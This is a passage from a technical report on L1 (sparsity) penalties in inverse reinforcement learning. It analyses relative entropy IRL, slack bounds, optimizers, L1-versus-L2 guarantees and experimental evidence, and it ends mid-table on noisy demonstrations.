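The gradient requires the model's feature expectations, which depend on the unknown $D$. Boularias and colleagues estimate them by importance sampling. They run some policy $\pi$ in the environment, record $N$ trajectories, and give each one the weight

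$$\rho_k = \frac{U(\tau_k)}{\pi(\tau_k)}\exp(w\cdot f(\tau_k)), \qquad \mathbb{E}_w[f_j] \approx \frac{\sum_k \rho_k f_j(\tau_k)}{\sum_k \rho_k},$$

where $\pi(\tau_k)$ is the probability of the trajectory's actions under $\pi$. The factor $D$ cancels because the sampled trajectories come from the same environment as the model's. This is what makes the method model-free.

Keeping $D$ as a factor also brings back the problem with luck. With a random baseline policy, the method fits the same model that gave the level crossing a two-thirds probability of being open. $D$ also includes the starting state, so if demonstrations begin in different places, the model can match their features partly by making favourable starts more likely.

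The estimate is also limited by the samples, because it is a weighted average of sampled totals and can't go outside their range. If no sampled trajectory reaches the goal, the estimated number of goal visits is zero whatever the weights are, and the goal's weight grows without limit unless the slack is large enough to cover the observed average. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) addresses the sampling problem for rewards represented by neural networks. Gleave and Toyer describe the method as improving the sampling policy with a few steps of reinforcement learning after each change to the reward, so that the samples stay close to what the current model predicts.

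### How large the slack should be

Boularias and colleagues propose setting the slack from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. In this report's notation, with trajectories of $H$ steps, their formula is

$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1-\delta)}{2m}}\;\cdot\;\frac{1-\gamma^{H+1}}{1-\gamma}\;\cdot\;\big(\max f_j - \min f_j\big).$$

The last two factors together bound the range of a trajectory's total.

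The paper calls $\delta$ a confidence probability, but also describes it as an upper bound on the probability of a large error. The formula fits only the first description. With ten demonstrations, $\delta = 0.95$ gives a slack of 39% of the range. An analyst who takes $\delta$ to be the error probability and enters 0.05 gets a slack of 5% of the range, for which Hoeffding's inequality gives no guarantee. Even when $\delta$ is read as a confidence probability, the formula covers errors in only one direction, and a 95% guarantee in both directions needs a slack of 43% of the range.

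The formula also treats each feature separately. The usual way to cover all features at once is a union bound, which divides the permitted error probability among them. With ten demonstrations and the 290 features in the paper's largest experiment, this raises the slack to 68% of the range.

Such thresholds can be far too cautious. In the racetrack experiment below, the formula with $\delta = 0.95$ gives a threshold of about 13 for a binary feature. If a car crosses the finish line only once per demonstration, the finish-line feature totals at most 1, so its weight would stay at zero. The learned reward did favour the finish line, so Boularias and colleagues probably used smaller thresholds, but they don't report them.

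### The claimed bound on lost return

Boularias and colleagues state that the expected return of the policy extracted from $P$ differs from the expert's by at most $\sum_j \varepsilon_j|w_j|$, where the $w_j$ are "the reward weights". Whether this is true depends on which reward they mean.

If $w^*$ is the expert's true weight vector, the constraints imply that the return predicted by $P$ is within $\sum_j \varepsilon_j|w^*_j|$ of the average return in the demonstrations. The analyst doesn't know $w^*$, but can calculate the same sum with the learned weight vector $w$. The optimality conditions make $\sum_j \varepsilon_j|w_j|$ equal to the gap in return under the learned reward, rather than the true reward.

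The commuter with two routes to work shows that the sum with learned weights doesn't bound the loss under the true reward. With a slack of 0.2, the learned reward had a single nonzero weight, −0.116 per minute, so the sum is 0.2 × 0.116 = 0.023. If she actually cares only about turns, with a weight of 0.21, the model loses 0.028 under her true reward because its expected number of turns is 0.13 below her average. That loss is larger than 0.023 but smaller than 0.042, the sum with her true weights.

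The observed averages differ from the expert's true expectations because of sampling error. If each is off by up to $\varepsilon_j$, the bound on the gap doubles to $2\sum_j \varepsilon_j|w^*_j|$.

More seriously, there may be no policy that reproduces $P$. The driver who always takes the main road averages 20 minutes, and $P$ matches this average with no slack, so the bound is zero. But the policy extracted from $P$ takes the back road 49% of the time and averages 22.4 minutes, so the bound fails even with unlimited data. If the dynamics are deterministic and the start is fixed, some policy can reproduce $P$, and the bound holds with the true weights and the allowance for sampling error.

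Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, prove a similar guarantee that avoids the confusion over weights. They predict the joint behaviour of players in a game whose payoffs are linear in known features. They use regret instead of return. Regret here is the most that any player could gain on average by a rule such as "whenever you would choose x, choose y instead". If the fitted distribution violates their constraints by at most $\nu$, its regret exceeds that of the observed behaviour by at most $\nu\sum_j|w_j|$ for every weight vector $w$. The guarantee therefore covers the players' unknown true weights.

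Waugh and colleagues use one slack variable for all constraints and penalize it linearly with coefficient $C$. In the dual problem, $C$ becomes an upper bound on the sum of the multipliers, which serve as utility weights. This is again an L1 restriction, but with a fixed bound instead of a penalty on the weights.

### Racetrack, gridworld and ball-in-a-cup

Boularias and colleagues tested relative entropy IRL on three tasks. They compared it with maximum-entropy IRL using a learned transition model, with a model-free version of maximum margin planning (an IRL method that repeatedly solves for a near-optimal policy), and with copying the expert's action in the nearest demonstrated states. In the first two tasks, they scored each learned reward by computing its optimal policy with the true transition probabilities. This is a sensible test of the reward, but not of the bound, which concerns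 the policy extracted from $P$.

The racetrack had 5,100 states, each a combination of position and velocity. Acceleration worked 90% of the time at low speed and 20% at high speed. The true reward was 5 for reaching the finish line and −1 for going off the track. Relative entropy IRL and maximum-entropy IRL both learned rewards close to the true one from ten demonstrations. The maximum-entropy method had an advantage because it received a list of possible next states and had to learn only the success probabilities. Maximum margin planning did worse, and copying the demonstrator needed about 100 demonstrations to become optimal.

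The only three features were finish line, off-track and a constant equal to 1 in every state. Since all demonstrations had the same length, the constant's total never varied, and an exact L1 solution would set its weight to zero. The other two features both mattered, so the constant was the only one for feature selection to remove.

The gridworld had 50 × 50 cells. The goal gave a reward of 1, and every other cell gave −1 with probability one third. Moves failed 30% of the time. The analyst again had ten 100-step demonstrations. The maximum-entropy method hadn't learned that the goal was valuable, so its policy earned an average reward of zero. Boularias and colleagues attribute this failure to the method's inaccurate transition model. Relative entropy IRL learned a reward similar to the expert's using only ten additional trajectories of random actions.

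That result is hard to assess because the paper doesn't specify the gridworld's features. If every cell had its own feature, the demonstrations and random trajectories together could have visited at most about 2,000 of the 2,500 cells, leaving no evidence about the rest. The true reward also wasn't sparse in states, since more than 800 cells had a nonzero reward.

Ball-in-a-cup is a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. Boularias and colleagues recorded 17 human movements and used ten successful ones as demonstrations. They slightly altered the other seven so that the ball missed the cup, and used them as starting points for a local policy search. The reward had 29 features, such as positions, velocities and whether the ball was in the cup, in each of ten time windows, for a total of 290. With 1,000 sampled trajectories, the learned reward led to a 100%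 success rate, averaged over three runs, while maximum margin planning needed more samples.

An L1 penalty seems most useful for problems like this one, with 290 features and ten demonstrations. But the paper doesn't report how many weights were nonzero or what happened without the penalty. It doesn't isolate the penalty's effect in the other two tasks either. The experiments mainly show the benefit of not having to learn a transition model.

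The time windows also suggest another kind of sparsity, since only a few moments may matter. Arenz (2014) studies rewards that are sparse in time in *Feature Extraction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but recovers them by matching the distribution of states at each step instead of penalising weights.

### Optimizers that give exact zeros

An L1 objective has exact zeros at its minimum, but a solver may never reach them. Boularias and colleagues use a subgradient method, which changes each weight in proportion to

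$$\tilde f_j - \mathbb{E}_w[f_j] - \alpha_j\varepsilon_j,$$

with $\alpha_j = 1$ if $w_j \geq 0$ and $-1$ otherwise. When a weight is close to zero, a step usually carries it past zero, and the next step pushes it back. A weight that happens to be exactly zero doesn't stay there either. The racetrack's constant feature has no gap between its observed and predicted totals, so a weight of zero would become slightly negative at the next step.

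A proximal method separates the two parts of the objective. It first takes a gradient step of size $a$ on the log loss alone, then soft-thresholds the result:

$$v_j = w_j + a\big(\tilde f_j - \mathbb{E}_w[f_j]\big), \qquad w_j \leftarrow \operatorname{sign}(v_j)\max(|v_j| - a\varepsilon_j,\ 0).$$

The table shows both methods applied to the weight for "central" in the car park example, starting from its exact-matching value, with a slack of 0.10 and a step size of 1.

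| Step | Subgradient | Proximal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.201 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 3 | −0.031 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.127 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0 |

The updates are identical until one of them would move a weight across zero. Smaller steps would reduce the subgradient method's swings, but an analyst would still have to choose a cutoff below which to treat a weight as zero.

Orthant-wise methods rely on the L1 penalty being linear as long as no weight changes sign. At each iteration they fix the sign of every weight, giving a zero weight the sign of the direction that would improve the objective. If neither direction would, the weight stays at zero. They can then use a fast method for smooth functions, setting to zero any weight that would change sign.

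Waugh and colleagues write each multiplier as the difference of two positive numbers and update both by multiplication. Neither number can reach zero, so the multiplier is exactly zero only if the two happen to be equal.

With importance sampling, a solver that draws new trajectories at every step can move an irrelevant weight away from zero, even if it uses a proximal method, because random errors in the estimated expectations can exceed the slack. Using one fixed set of trajectories avoids this. The sampled objective is then an ordinary convex function, and the weights that are zero at its minimum are well defined, though they depend on the sample.

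### Path-integral IRL

*Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues, 2013) uses an L1 penalty explicitly to select features for robot arms. The method requires only that each demonstration be locally optimal, meaning better than similar movements. This avoids solving for the best movement under each candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation for a whole arm.

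As Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson describe in *Reproducing Expert-Like Motion in Deformable Environments Using Active Learning and IOC*, the algorithm generates a set of random variations around each demonstration, computes the features of them all, and fits weights that favour the demonstration over its variations. In maximum-entropy form, with $\tau_{i0}$ as demonstration $i$ and $\tau_{i1},\dots,\tau_{iK}$ as its variations, the objective is

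$$\min_w\ \left[-\sum_{i=1}^m \log\frac{\exp(w\cdot f(\tau_{i0}))}{\sum_{k=0}^K \exp(w\cdot f(\tau_{ik}))} + \lambda\sum_j|w_j|\right].$$

This objective is convex and the samples stay fixed, so a proximal or orthant-wise solver can find stable zeros. Kalakrishnan and colleagues applied their method to choosing among the joint positions that put a robot's hand in the same place, and to planning movements for grasping and manipulation. They report that it outperformed earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings.

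The size of the random variations affects how sparse the result is. For smooth features and symmetric variations, the average difference in feature values between a demonstration and its variations shrinks with the square of the variations' size. Halving that size makes the log-likelihood gradient for each feature about four times smaller at $w = 0$, so the same $\lambda$ is likely to remove more features. Interpreting $\lambda$ therefore requires knowing how the variations were sampled.

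A zero weight can also mean that the demonstrations didn't test the feature. Phillips-Grafflin and Berenson wanted to learn how sensitive different objects are, such as the organs around a surgeon's probe. If neither a demonstration nor its variations touch an object, an L1 penalty would set its sensitivity to zero for the same reason as the commuter's bridge, and a planner would treat the object as safe to touch. Their own objective has no L1 penalty, and they instead ask the user for demonstrations that compare neighbouring objects.

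In path integral control problems, an exponential distribution over trajectories is correct even when the dynamics are random. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, state the condition for this. The noise must enter through the same controls as the agent's actions, and the cost weight on each control must be inversely proportional to its noise variance. The agent can then steer towards any outcome that noise might produce, at a control cost that matches the outcome's improbability, so the model's "log cost" of luck corresponds to a control cost the agent could actually incur. A robot arm may roughly satisfy this condition, but a driver at a railway crossing doesn't, because the driver's controls can't affect whether a train comes.

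Aghasadeghi and Bretl also address the limits of local samples. After each fit, they compute the best trajectory under the current reward, add it to the sample set and fit again. This can correct a reward that ranks a distant trajectory above the demonstration, but it brings back the planning step. They tested it, without an L1 penalty, on a simulated point mass with one demonstration, 50 samples and six features, and describe the results as preliminary.

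### What "regularized IRL" means

Jeon and colleagues use "regularized IRL" for methods that add a convex penalty, with entropy as the standard example, to the agent's policy. The penalty gives each reward a unique optimal policy, so a constant reward can no longer explain every behaviour. Papers that use the term usually don't mean a penalty on the reward weights.

An entropy penalty on the policy doesn't make the reward sparse. With this penalty, one solution that Jeon and colleagues derive is $r(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a\mid s)$, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. For a commuter who takes the motorway on 70% of mornings and side streets on the rest, this gives rewards of −0.36 for the motorway and −1.20 for the side streets. An action's reward is zero only if the expert always takes that action in that state.

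Some policy penalties set action probabilities, rather than reward weights, to exactly zero. Tsallis entropy, a generalisation of ordinary entropy, can do this for poor actions. L1-regularized maximum-entropy IRL regularizes the policy with entropy and the reward weights with an L1 penalty.

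## What sparsity buys when demonstrations are few

With ten demonstrations and 290 features, as in the ball-in-a-cup experiment, exact matching can overfit badly. How much an L1 penalty helps depends on the number of demonstrations, the number of features and how many of the features matter.

### A bound on the excess loss

Dudík and colleagues prove a guarantee for density estimation. Let $\bar f_j$ be the demonstrator's true average for feature $j$, and let $\bar L(w)$ be the true log loss, meaning the expected log loss on a new outcome. Suppose that every feature lies between 0 and 1, that the $m$ observed outcomes are independent, and that all $n$ features have the slack

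$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2n/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted weights $\hat w$ satisfy

$$\bar L(\hat w) \le \bar L(w^*) + 2\varepsilon\,\|w^*\|_1$$

for every weight vector $w^*$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. The most useful choice of $w^*$ is the best set of weights that unlimited data could have given. The demonstrator doesn't have to follow the model exactly.

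The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that one observed average differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$, which equals $\delta/n$ for this choice of $\varepsilon$. Summing over the $n$ features bounds the chance of any such error by $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every observed average is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one.

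The rest is algebra. Apart from a constant, the true loss and the sample loss differ by $w\cdot(\tilde f - \bar f)$, which is at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ in size. The constant cancels, so

$$\bar L(\hat w) \le L(\hat w) + \varepsilon\|\hat w\|_1 \le L(w^*) + \varepsilon\|w^*\|_1 \le \bar L(w^*) + 2\varepsilon\|w^*\|_1.$$

The middle step holds because $\hat w$ minimises the penalised loss. The penalty works here because it is as large as the worst error sampling could have introduced.

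With $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 features, the slack is 0.46 for 20 demonstrations and 0.064 for 1,000. Increasing the number of features to 10,000 raises the slack for 1,000 demonstrations by only a quarter, to 0.080, and 56% more demonstrations would offset the increase. Dudík and colleagues also cover infinitely many yes/no features, provided the class has a finite VC dimension (the largest number of points that it can label in every possible way). For all possible thresholds on one variable, their formula gives a slack of 0.12 with 1,000 observations.

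Setting $w^* = 0$ shows that the fitted model is no worse than the baseline, again with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound can guarantee an improvement only if the largest gap between a true average and the baseline's prediction exceeds $2\varepsilon$, because no weights $w^*$ can reduce the baseline's true loss by more than $\|w^*\|_1$ times that gap. With 100 features and 20 demonstrations, $2\varepsilon$ is 0.91, so the bound cannot guarantee an improvement from features that the baseline predicts to average near 0.5. With 1,000 demonstrations, $2\varepsilon$ is 0.13.

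The bound also doesn't show that the penalty always beats exact matching. If the model is right and $m$ is much larger than $n$, the textbook approximation for the expected excess loss of maximum likelihood is $n/2m$, which is 0.05 for 100 features and 1,000 demonstrations. For the same numbers, the L1 bound is 0.39 if three features have true weights of 1 and the rest have weights of 0. With 10,000 features, the approximation no longer applies, but the L1 bound rises only to 0.48.

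### An average case

Bounds like this one cover the worst case, whereas this example covers an average one. Suppose the analyst describes car parks by 100 yes/no features, which the baseline treats as independent coin flips. The driver chooses a covered car park 70% of the time and doesn't care about the other 99 features. The table gives the expected excess log loss relative to the true distribution for each penalty, at the strength that minimises it.

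| Trips observed | Baseline | Exact matching | Squared penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.082 | 2.7 | 0.080 | 0.079 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.51 | 0.071 | 0.031 |
| 1,000 | 0.082 | 0.050 | 0.032 | 0.003 |

(The 2.7 leaves out roughly one sample in a thousand, in which some feature never varies and the loss of exact matching is infinite.)

With 20 trips, the L1 penalty prevents a very poor result but hardly improves on the baseline, because a slack large enough to suppress 99 irrelevant features usually suppresses the relevant one too. With 100 trips, the L1 penalty removes more than 60% of the baseline's excess loss, while the squared penalty removes about 13%. In this example, sparsity helps most when there is enough data to detect the relevant feature but too little to estimate the irrelevant ones accurately. Fewer trips would be enough to detect a stronger preference for covered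 car parks.

### Why the sample size counts trajectories

In IRL, each outcome is a whole trajectory and its features are discounted totals, which can exceed 1. The analyst then has to multiply the slack for each feature by the range of its total, as in Boularias and colleagues' formula. For a feature between 0 and 1, with 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, the range is at most about 63, which can raise the slack for 100 features and 20 demonstrations from 0.46 to 29. The true range is often much smaller. If no route crosses the bridge more than once, the range for bridge crossings is at most 1, however long the routes are.

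The steps of a trajectory aren't independent, so counting each one as an observation makes the slack too small. For ten demonstrations of 100 steps, with 100 features averaged over the steps, this gives a slack of 0.064 instead of the correct 0.64. Without discounting, the bound on the loss of a whole trajectory grows in proportion to the length of the demonstrations, so the bound per step stays the same.

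The same argument works for random dynamics with causal entropy, at least without discounting and with a fixed start. If we drop the penalty term from the relaxed-matching objective and replace $\tilde f$ with $\bar f$, the objective becomes the true expected log loss of the demonstrator's actions, so the same three inequalities hold. Random transitions still add noise to $\tilde f$, but the slack already allows for it.

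Steps do count if the analyst has one long recording in which the influence of the starting state fades quickly. For this case, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov, 2025) bounds the error of the estimated policy by roughly a complexity term times $\tau_{\text{mix}}/N$, plus error from the choice of policy class and penalty. Here $N$ is the number of steps and $\tau_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixing time, after which the starting state has little effect on where the agent is. By this measure, 1,000 steps with a mixing time of 50 count as about 20 independent observations.

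Belomestny and colleagues' result doesn't support an L1 penalty on reward weights. They mention a penalty that encourages sparse rewards, but instead they penalize the policy when fitting it, and choose the reward with the smallest mean square among those that explain the policy. For a policy class with $n$ adjustable weights, their complexity term grows roughly in proportion to $n$, not $\ln n$.

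### L1 against L2

Dudík and colleagues prove a similar bound for a penalty on $\|w\|_2$, the unsquared length of the weight vector. This bound does not depend explicitly on the number of features, but it grows with the largest distance between two feature vectors, which can reach $\sqrt n$ for $n$ features between 0 and 1. Adding irrelevant features can therefore make the L2 bound grow as fast as about $\sqrt n$, while the L1 bound grows only as about $\sqrt{\ln n}$.

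If there are 1,000 demonstrations and only one of 100 features is relevant, with a weight of 1, the excess loss is at most 0.13 under the L1 bound and 1.2 under the L2 bound. With 10,000 features, these limits rise to 0.16 and 12.

L1's advantage shrinks as more features matter. With $s$ weights of equal size, the L1 bound grows in proportion to $s$ and the L2 bound in proportion to $\sqrt s$. For 100 features, L1 has the better bound until about 90 are relevant. The crossover can come much earlier if each trajectory involves only a few features. Suppose a grid has 10,000 cells, each with a feature that records whether a trajectory visits it, and every trajectory visits 50 cells. The Euclidean distance between two feature vectors is then at most 10 instead of 100, and L2 has the better bound if more than about 58 cells matter equally.

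L1 also does worse on average than a squared penalty when relevance is spread across many features. Suppose the driver has a slight preference about each of the 100 car park features, so that each true average is 0.55. After 100 trips, the baseline and exact matching both have an expected excess loss of about 0.50. The best L1 penalty reduces it to 0.35 and the best squared penalty to 0.25.

A comparison of upper bounds can't prove that L2 does badly, and Dudík and colleagues note that it may do better in practice than its guarantee. *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) gives stronger evidence for logistic regression. If a few features with bounded weights are enough to predict well, the number of examples that L1-penalised regression needs grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the total number of features. Rotating all the inputs rotates the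 L2-penalised weights in the same way and leaves every prediction unchanged, so L2 does not favour weight vectors that lie along the original axes. Ng proved that for any rotationally invariant method like this, there is a problem with a single relevant feature that requires a number of examples at least proportional to $n$.

Ng's result applies directly to IRL when the demonstrations are independent choices between pairs of routes, because the trajectory model is then a logistic regression on the difference between the two routes' features. The advantage of L1 depends on the analyst supplying features in which the demonstrator's preferences are sparse. Replacing minutes and turns with two mixtures of them can remove that advantage, though it makes no difference to a rotation-invariant method.

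Ng's simulations used 100 or 200 examples and up to 1,000 features. In some, only one feature was relevant; in others, three were, or each feature was half as relevant as the one before. With 100 examples, the L1 method's error barely rose as he added irrelevant features, while the L2 method's error approached 50%, no better than guessing. The relevant features had large effects, which helps explain why 100 examples were enough. In the single-feature case, the weight was 10 on a normally distributed input, so the feature almost determined the label. None of the simulations tested the situation that favours L2, in which many features have similar importance.

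### A prior that would have to tighten with more data

For a given dataset, relaxed matching and the MAP estimate give the same result when $b = 1/(m\varepsilon)$, so a slack of 0.10 with 20 trips corresponds to $b = 0.5$. But the two interpretations imply different choices when more data arrive.

An analyst who treats the Laplace prior as a belief about the driver keeps $b$ fixed, so the slack falls as $1/m$, faster than the $1/\sqrt m$ sampling errors it is meant to cover. The next table shows the consequence for the driver who cares only about covered car parks. The confidence slack comes from the bound with $\delta = 0.05$, and the best slack is the one used for the L1 column in the earlier table.

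| Trips | Slack if $b = 0.5$ | Confidence slack | Best slack | $b$ that gives the best slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The best slack stays at about two to two and a half standard errors, so it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. To match it, the prior would have to tighten as the analyst collected more data. That makes no sense as a belief, since the driver's preferences don't weaken because someone has watched her longer.

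With a fixed prior, more data also makes exact zeros rarer. If the driver is indifferent to a feature, its fitted weight is exactly zero 74% of the time after 20 trips but only 13% of the time after 1,000. The nonzero weights on such features are tiny by then, so each does little harm to predictions, but the fitted reward is no longer sparse.

The confidence reading is therefore more useful to an analyst who wants some reward weights to be exactly zero. A spike-and-slab prior avoids the mismatch because it doesn't need to change with the sample size.

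### Choosing the strength

Features differ in how much they vary, so a common slack is usually too large for some and too small for others. Dudík and colleagues use

$$\varepsilon_j = \beta_0\,\frac{\tilde\sigma_j}{\sqrt m},$$

where $\tilde\sigma_j$ is the standard deviation of feature $j$ in the sample and $\beta_0$ is a single number to tune. The slack is then $\beta_0$ standard errors. This is equivalent to rescaling every feature to unit variance and using a common slack, and it makes the fitted predictions independent of the units.

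For the commuter, it also removes the reason for choosing minutes over turns. Her minutes vary 1.5 times as much as her turns, and the gap in predicted minutes is 1.5 times the gap in predicted turns. The minutes-only reward, the turns-only reward and a range of mixtures between them therefore have the same penalised loss.

The rule fails for a feature that never varies in the demonstrations. The commuter has never taken the toll tunnel, so $\tilde\sigma_j$ and the slack are both zero, and the weight goes to minus infinity again. Dudík and colleagues require a positive slack in such cases. They also prove a version of the bound with a feature-specific slack that adds an allowance for error in the estimated variance. This allowance is large in small samples. With 100 features and 20 demonstrations, the formula gives a slack of 0.81 for a feature that hasn't varied, compared with 0.46 from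 the simpler formula. With 1,000 demonstrations, the refinement lowers the slack from 0.064 to 0.037, but it is of little use with ten or twenty.

Validation avoids the need for a formula. Ng holds out 30% of the examples, fits the model on the rest with the sum of absolute weights limited to 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and keeps the limit with the lowest held-out error. In IRL the analyst should hold out whole trajectories, for the same reason that $m$ counts trajectories. But validation is unreliable when the penalty matters most. Suppose we use three held-out mornings to choose between zero weights and a model that gives the motorway a probability of 70%. If the 70% model is exactly right, we will still choose zero weights 22% of the time. If the commuter is indifferent, we will choose the 70% model half the time. Rotating which mornings are held out makes better use of the ten mornings but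 adds no new data.

A Bayesian can instead put a prior on $b$. If its density is proportional to $b^{-\kappa-1}e^{-c/b}$, for positive constants $\kappa$ and $c$, integrating over $b$ replaces the L1 penalty on the total log-likelihood with

$$(n+\kappa)\,\log\big(c + \|w\|_1\big).$$

The slope of this penalty, $(n+\kappa)/(c+\|w\|_1)$, plays the role of $1/b$. With $\kappa = c = 1$ and 100 features whose weights add up to 3 in absolute value, the penalty acts like a prior with $b = 0.04$. Its strength therefore depends partly on the data, and adding irrelevant features increases it. But the effective $b$ converges as the weights do, so the slack still eventually falls as $1/m$. The penalty isn't convex, so the posterior may have several peaks. Integrating over $b$ matters because optimizing $b$ and $w$ jointly, with a flat prior on $b$, drives $b$ and all the weights to zero.

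### Evidence from bird sightings

The best test of these ideas on real data comes from ecology. Dudík (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation and Modeling Geographic Distributions of Species*, gives the small samples available for rare species as one reason to regularize. Dudík and colleagues modelled four North American bird species, with 198 (Hutton's Vireo) to 1,850 (Loggerhead Shrike) recorded locations each. The map had 58,065 usable cells, each described by seven variables such as elevation and rainfall. They randomly split each species' records in half ten times, each time training on one half and measuring log loss on the other.

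They compared several sets of features. One contained the seven variables, their squares and their pairwise products, 35 features in all. Another consisted of up to about 400,000 thresholds on the variables.

For the threshold features, the best $\beta_0$ was about 1 for all four species, particularly with larger samples. The log loss improved steadily as Dudík and colleagues added training records, despite the enormous number of features. The 35-feature set had no consistent best value, and the penalty mattered less as the sample grew. The main comparison used $\beta_0 = 0.1$ for this set, which was too low for two species with the smallest samples, and their models overfitted badly. As the theory predicts, the penalty mattered most when features were numerous and observations few.

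The theory does less well at predicting how strong the penalty should be. With 100 records and 400,000 yes/no features, the simple formula gives a slack of 0.29, while $\beta_0 = 1$ gives at most about 0.05. The slack that predicted best was therefore less than a fifth of the one that comes with a guarantee. One likely reason is that neighbouring thresholds are almost identical, so their errors are far from being 400,000 separate risks. (The slack of 0.10 in the car park example, with 20 trips and two features, was also about one standard error.)

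These experiments vary the strength of the L1 penalty but don't compare it with a squared penalty. Bird sightings also don't come from a sequence of decisions. Dudík's dissertation reports that regularization strategies significantly improved predictions on large real-world datasets, which supports regularization in general more than L1 in particular.

### Tests within IRL

There is little direct evidence from IRL. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have compared an L1 penalty on the reward weights, a squared penalty and no penalty using the same IRL model and the same few demonstrations. The improvement that Kalakrishnan and colleagues report for robot arms is over earlier algorithms, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. A few other experiments come closer to this comparison.

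In *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Komanduru and Honorio minimize the L1 norm of the state rewards $R$, subject to the expert's action being better than every alternative by at least 1 in every state. Each of these constraints has the form $F\cdot R \ge 1$, where the vector $F$ depends on the transition probabilities. The analyst knows the expert's policy and uses the data only to estimate these probabilities.

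Their guarantee uses the same inequality as the bound on log loss. If every entry of the estimated $F$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, the expert's true advantage under the fitted reward $\hat R$ is at least $1 - \varepsilon\|\hat R\|_1$, so a small L1 norm limits the effect of estimation errors. Suppose some reward with an L1 norm of 1 gives the expert's action a true advantage of at least $\beta$ everywhere. Then $\|\hat R\|_1$ is at most $1/(\beta - \varepsilon)$, and the expert's policy is optimal under $\hat R$ whenever $\varepsilon \le \beta/2$. The number of samples needed grows as $d^2\log(nk)/\beta^2$, for $n$ states, $k$ actions and at most $d$ possible next states per action.

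The experiments didn't test the logarithmic part, because every action could lead to every state, which makes $d$ equal to $n$. Komanduru and Honorio generated 30 random problems with five states and 30 with seven. They counted a success only if the expert's policy was optimal in every state under the true transitions. Their method's success rate reached nearly 100%, far above the rates for Ng and Russell's linear program, Bayesian IRL with a Laplace prior and two other methods. But Ng and Russell's program also has an L1 penalty and the Laplace prior implies one, so the penalty can't explain the difference. The required margin is a more likely explanation, because it targets the same condition used to count successes.

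The data requirement was also large. With $\beta$ at about 0.0032, as in the experiments, the full formula requires more than 200 million samples for the seven-state problem at 95% confidence.

Shehab and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for rewards whose changes over time are sparse. Their 5 × 5 gridworld had 50 time steps and a reward that changed five times. They used Hoeffding's inequality to set a tolerance around each estimated action probability, then looked for the fewest changes consistent with the data. The method found an average of 1.1 changes with 200,000 trajectories, an average of 3.5 with a million, and all five with eight million, and it never found more than five.

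These numbers are so large because the method estimates a separate set of action probabilities for every cell at every time step. If visits were spread evenly and an action had a probability of 0.2, 200,000 trajectories would leave a slack of about 0.14 in its log probability, which is larger than the first change in the reward (at most 0.1 for any state and action). With eight million trajectories, the slack would be 0.02. The experiment shows that when data are scarce, a sparsity preference with a cautious slack can return a reward that is too simple. It doesn't show whether that reward predicts better than a less sparse one fitted to the same trajectories.

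*Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) tests, with and without regularization, an algorithm that learns from a single demonstration. The task was to steer a point mass past four obstacles to a target. Regularization improved the behaviour of a basic version of the algorithm, although some of its paths still hit obstacles. The full algorithm with regularization did best.

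However, the regularization combined an L1 penalty of strength $10^{-6}$ with a squared penalty of strength $10^{-2}$, both on the change in the weights at each update. The squared penalty has the steeper slope for any change larger than 0.0001, so it probably accounted for most of the regularization. For a simulated robot arm with 37 features, where sparsity might have helped more, the researchers dropped both penalties and kept every weight between 0 and 1.

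The most recent test concerns how the penalty should shrink as data accumulate. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the rewards of many agents at once, with a penalty of strength $c/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the amount of data per agent. The penalty is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours rewards built from a few shared components rather than rewards with few nonzero weights. In a highway-driving task that compared $c$ values of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, 0.2 was best for every amount of data tested.

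If the ideal penalty had fallen as $1/m$, as a fixed prior implies, the best $c$ should have fallen too, although the coarse grid could miss a modest change. The researchers also tried the same schedule on two baselines, one that fitted each task separately and one that pooled all the tasks, but no penalty they tried improved either.

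## What sparsity buys when demonstrations are noisy

Demonstrations can be noisy for several reasons. Feature averages vary by chance between sets of trajectories. People make careless choices, which the rationality coefficient $\eta$ describes. Some trajectories may come from someone with a different goal, or all the demonstrators may share the same mistake. An L1 penalty on the reward weights handles chance variation well, but it discards more real preferences when demonstrators are careless, and it offers little protection against demonstrators with different goals or shared mistakes.

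### Chance variation and carelessness

If a driver doesn't care about a feature, a slack of two standard errors keeps that feature's weight at zero about 95% of the time. Chance errors average out as more trips come in, so the analyst can reduce the slack.

Carelessness doesn't average out in this way. Behaviour depends only on the product $\eta w$, so as $\eta$ falls, a demonstrator's choices move towards the baseline and her preferences produce smaller gaps for the analyst to detect. The table shows this for the driver whose weight for covered car parks is 0.847. The last column gives the number of trips at which the gap equals two standard errors.

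| $\eta$ | Long-run share of covered car parks | Fitted weight, slack 0.10 | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.405 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.604 | 0.017 | 92 |
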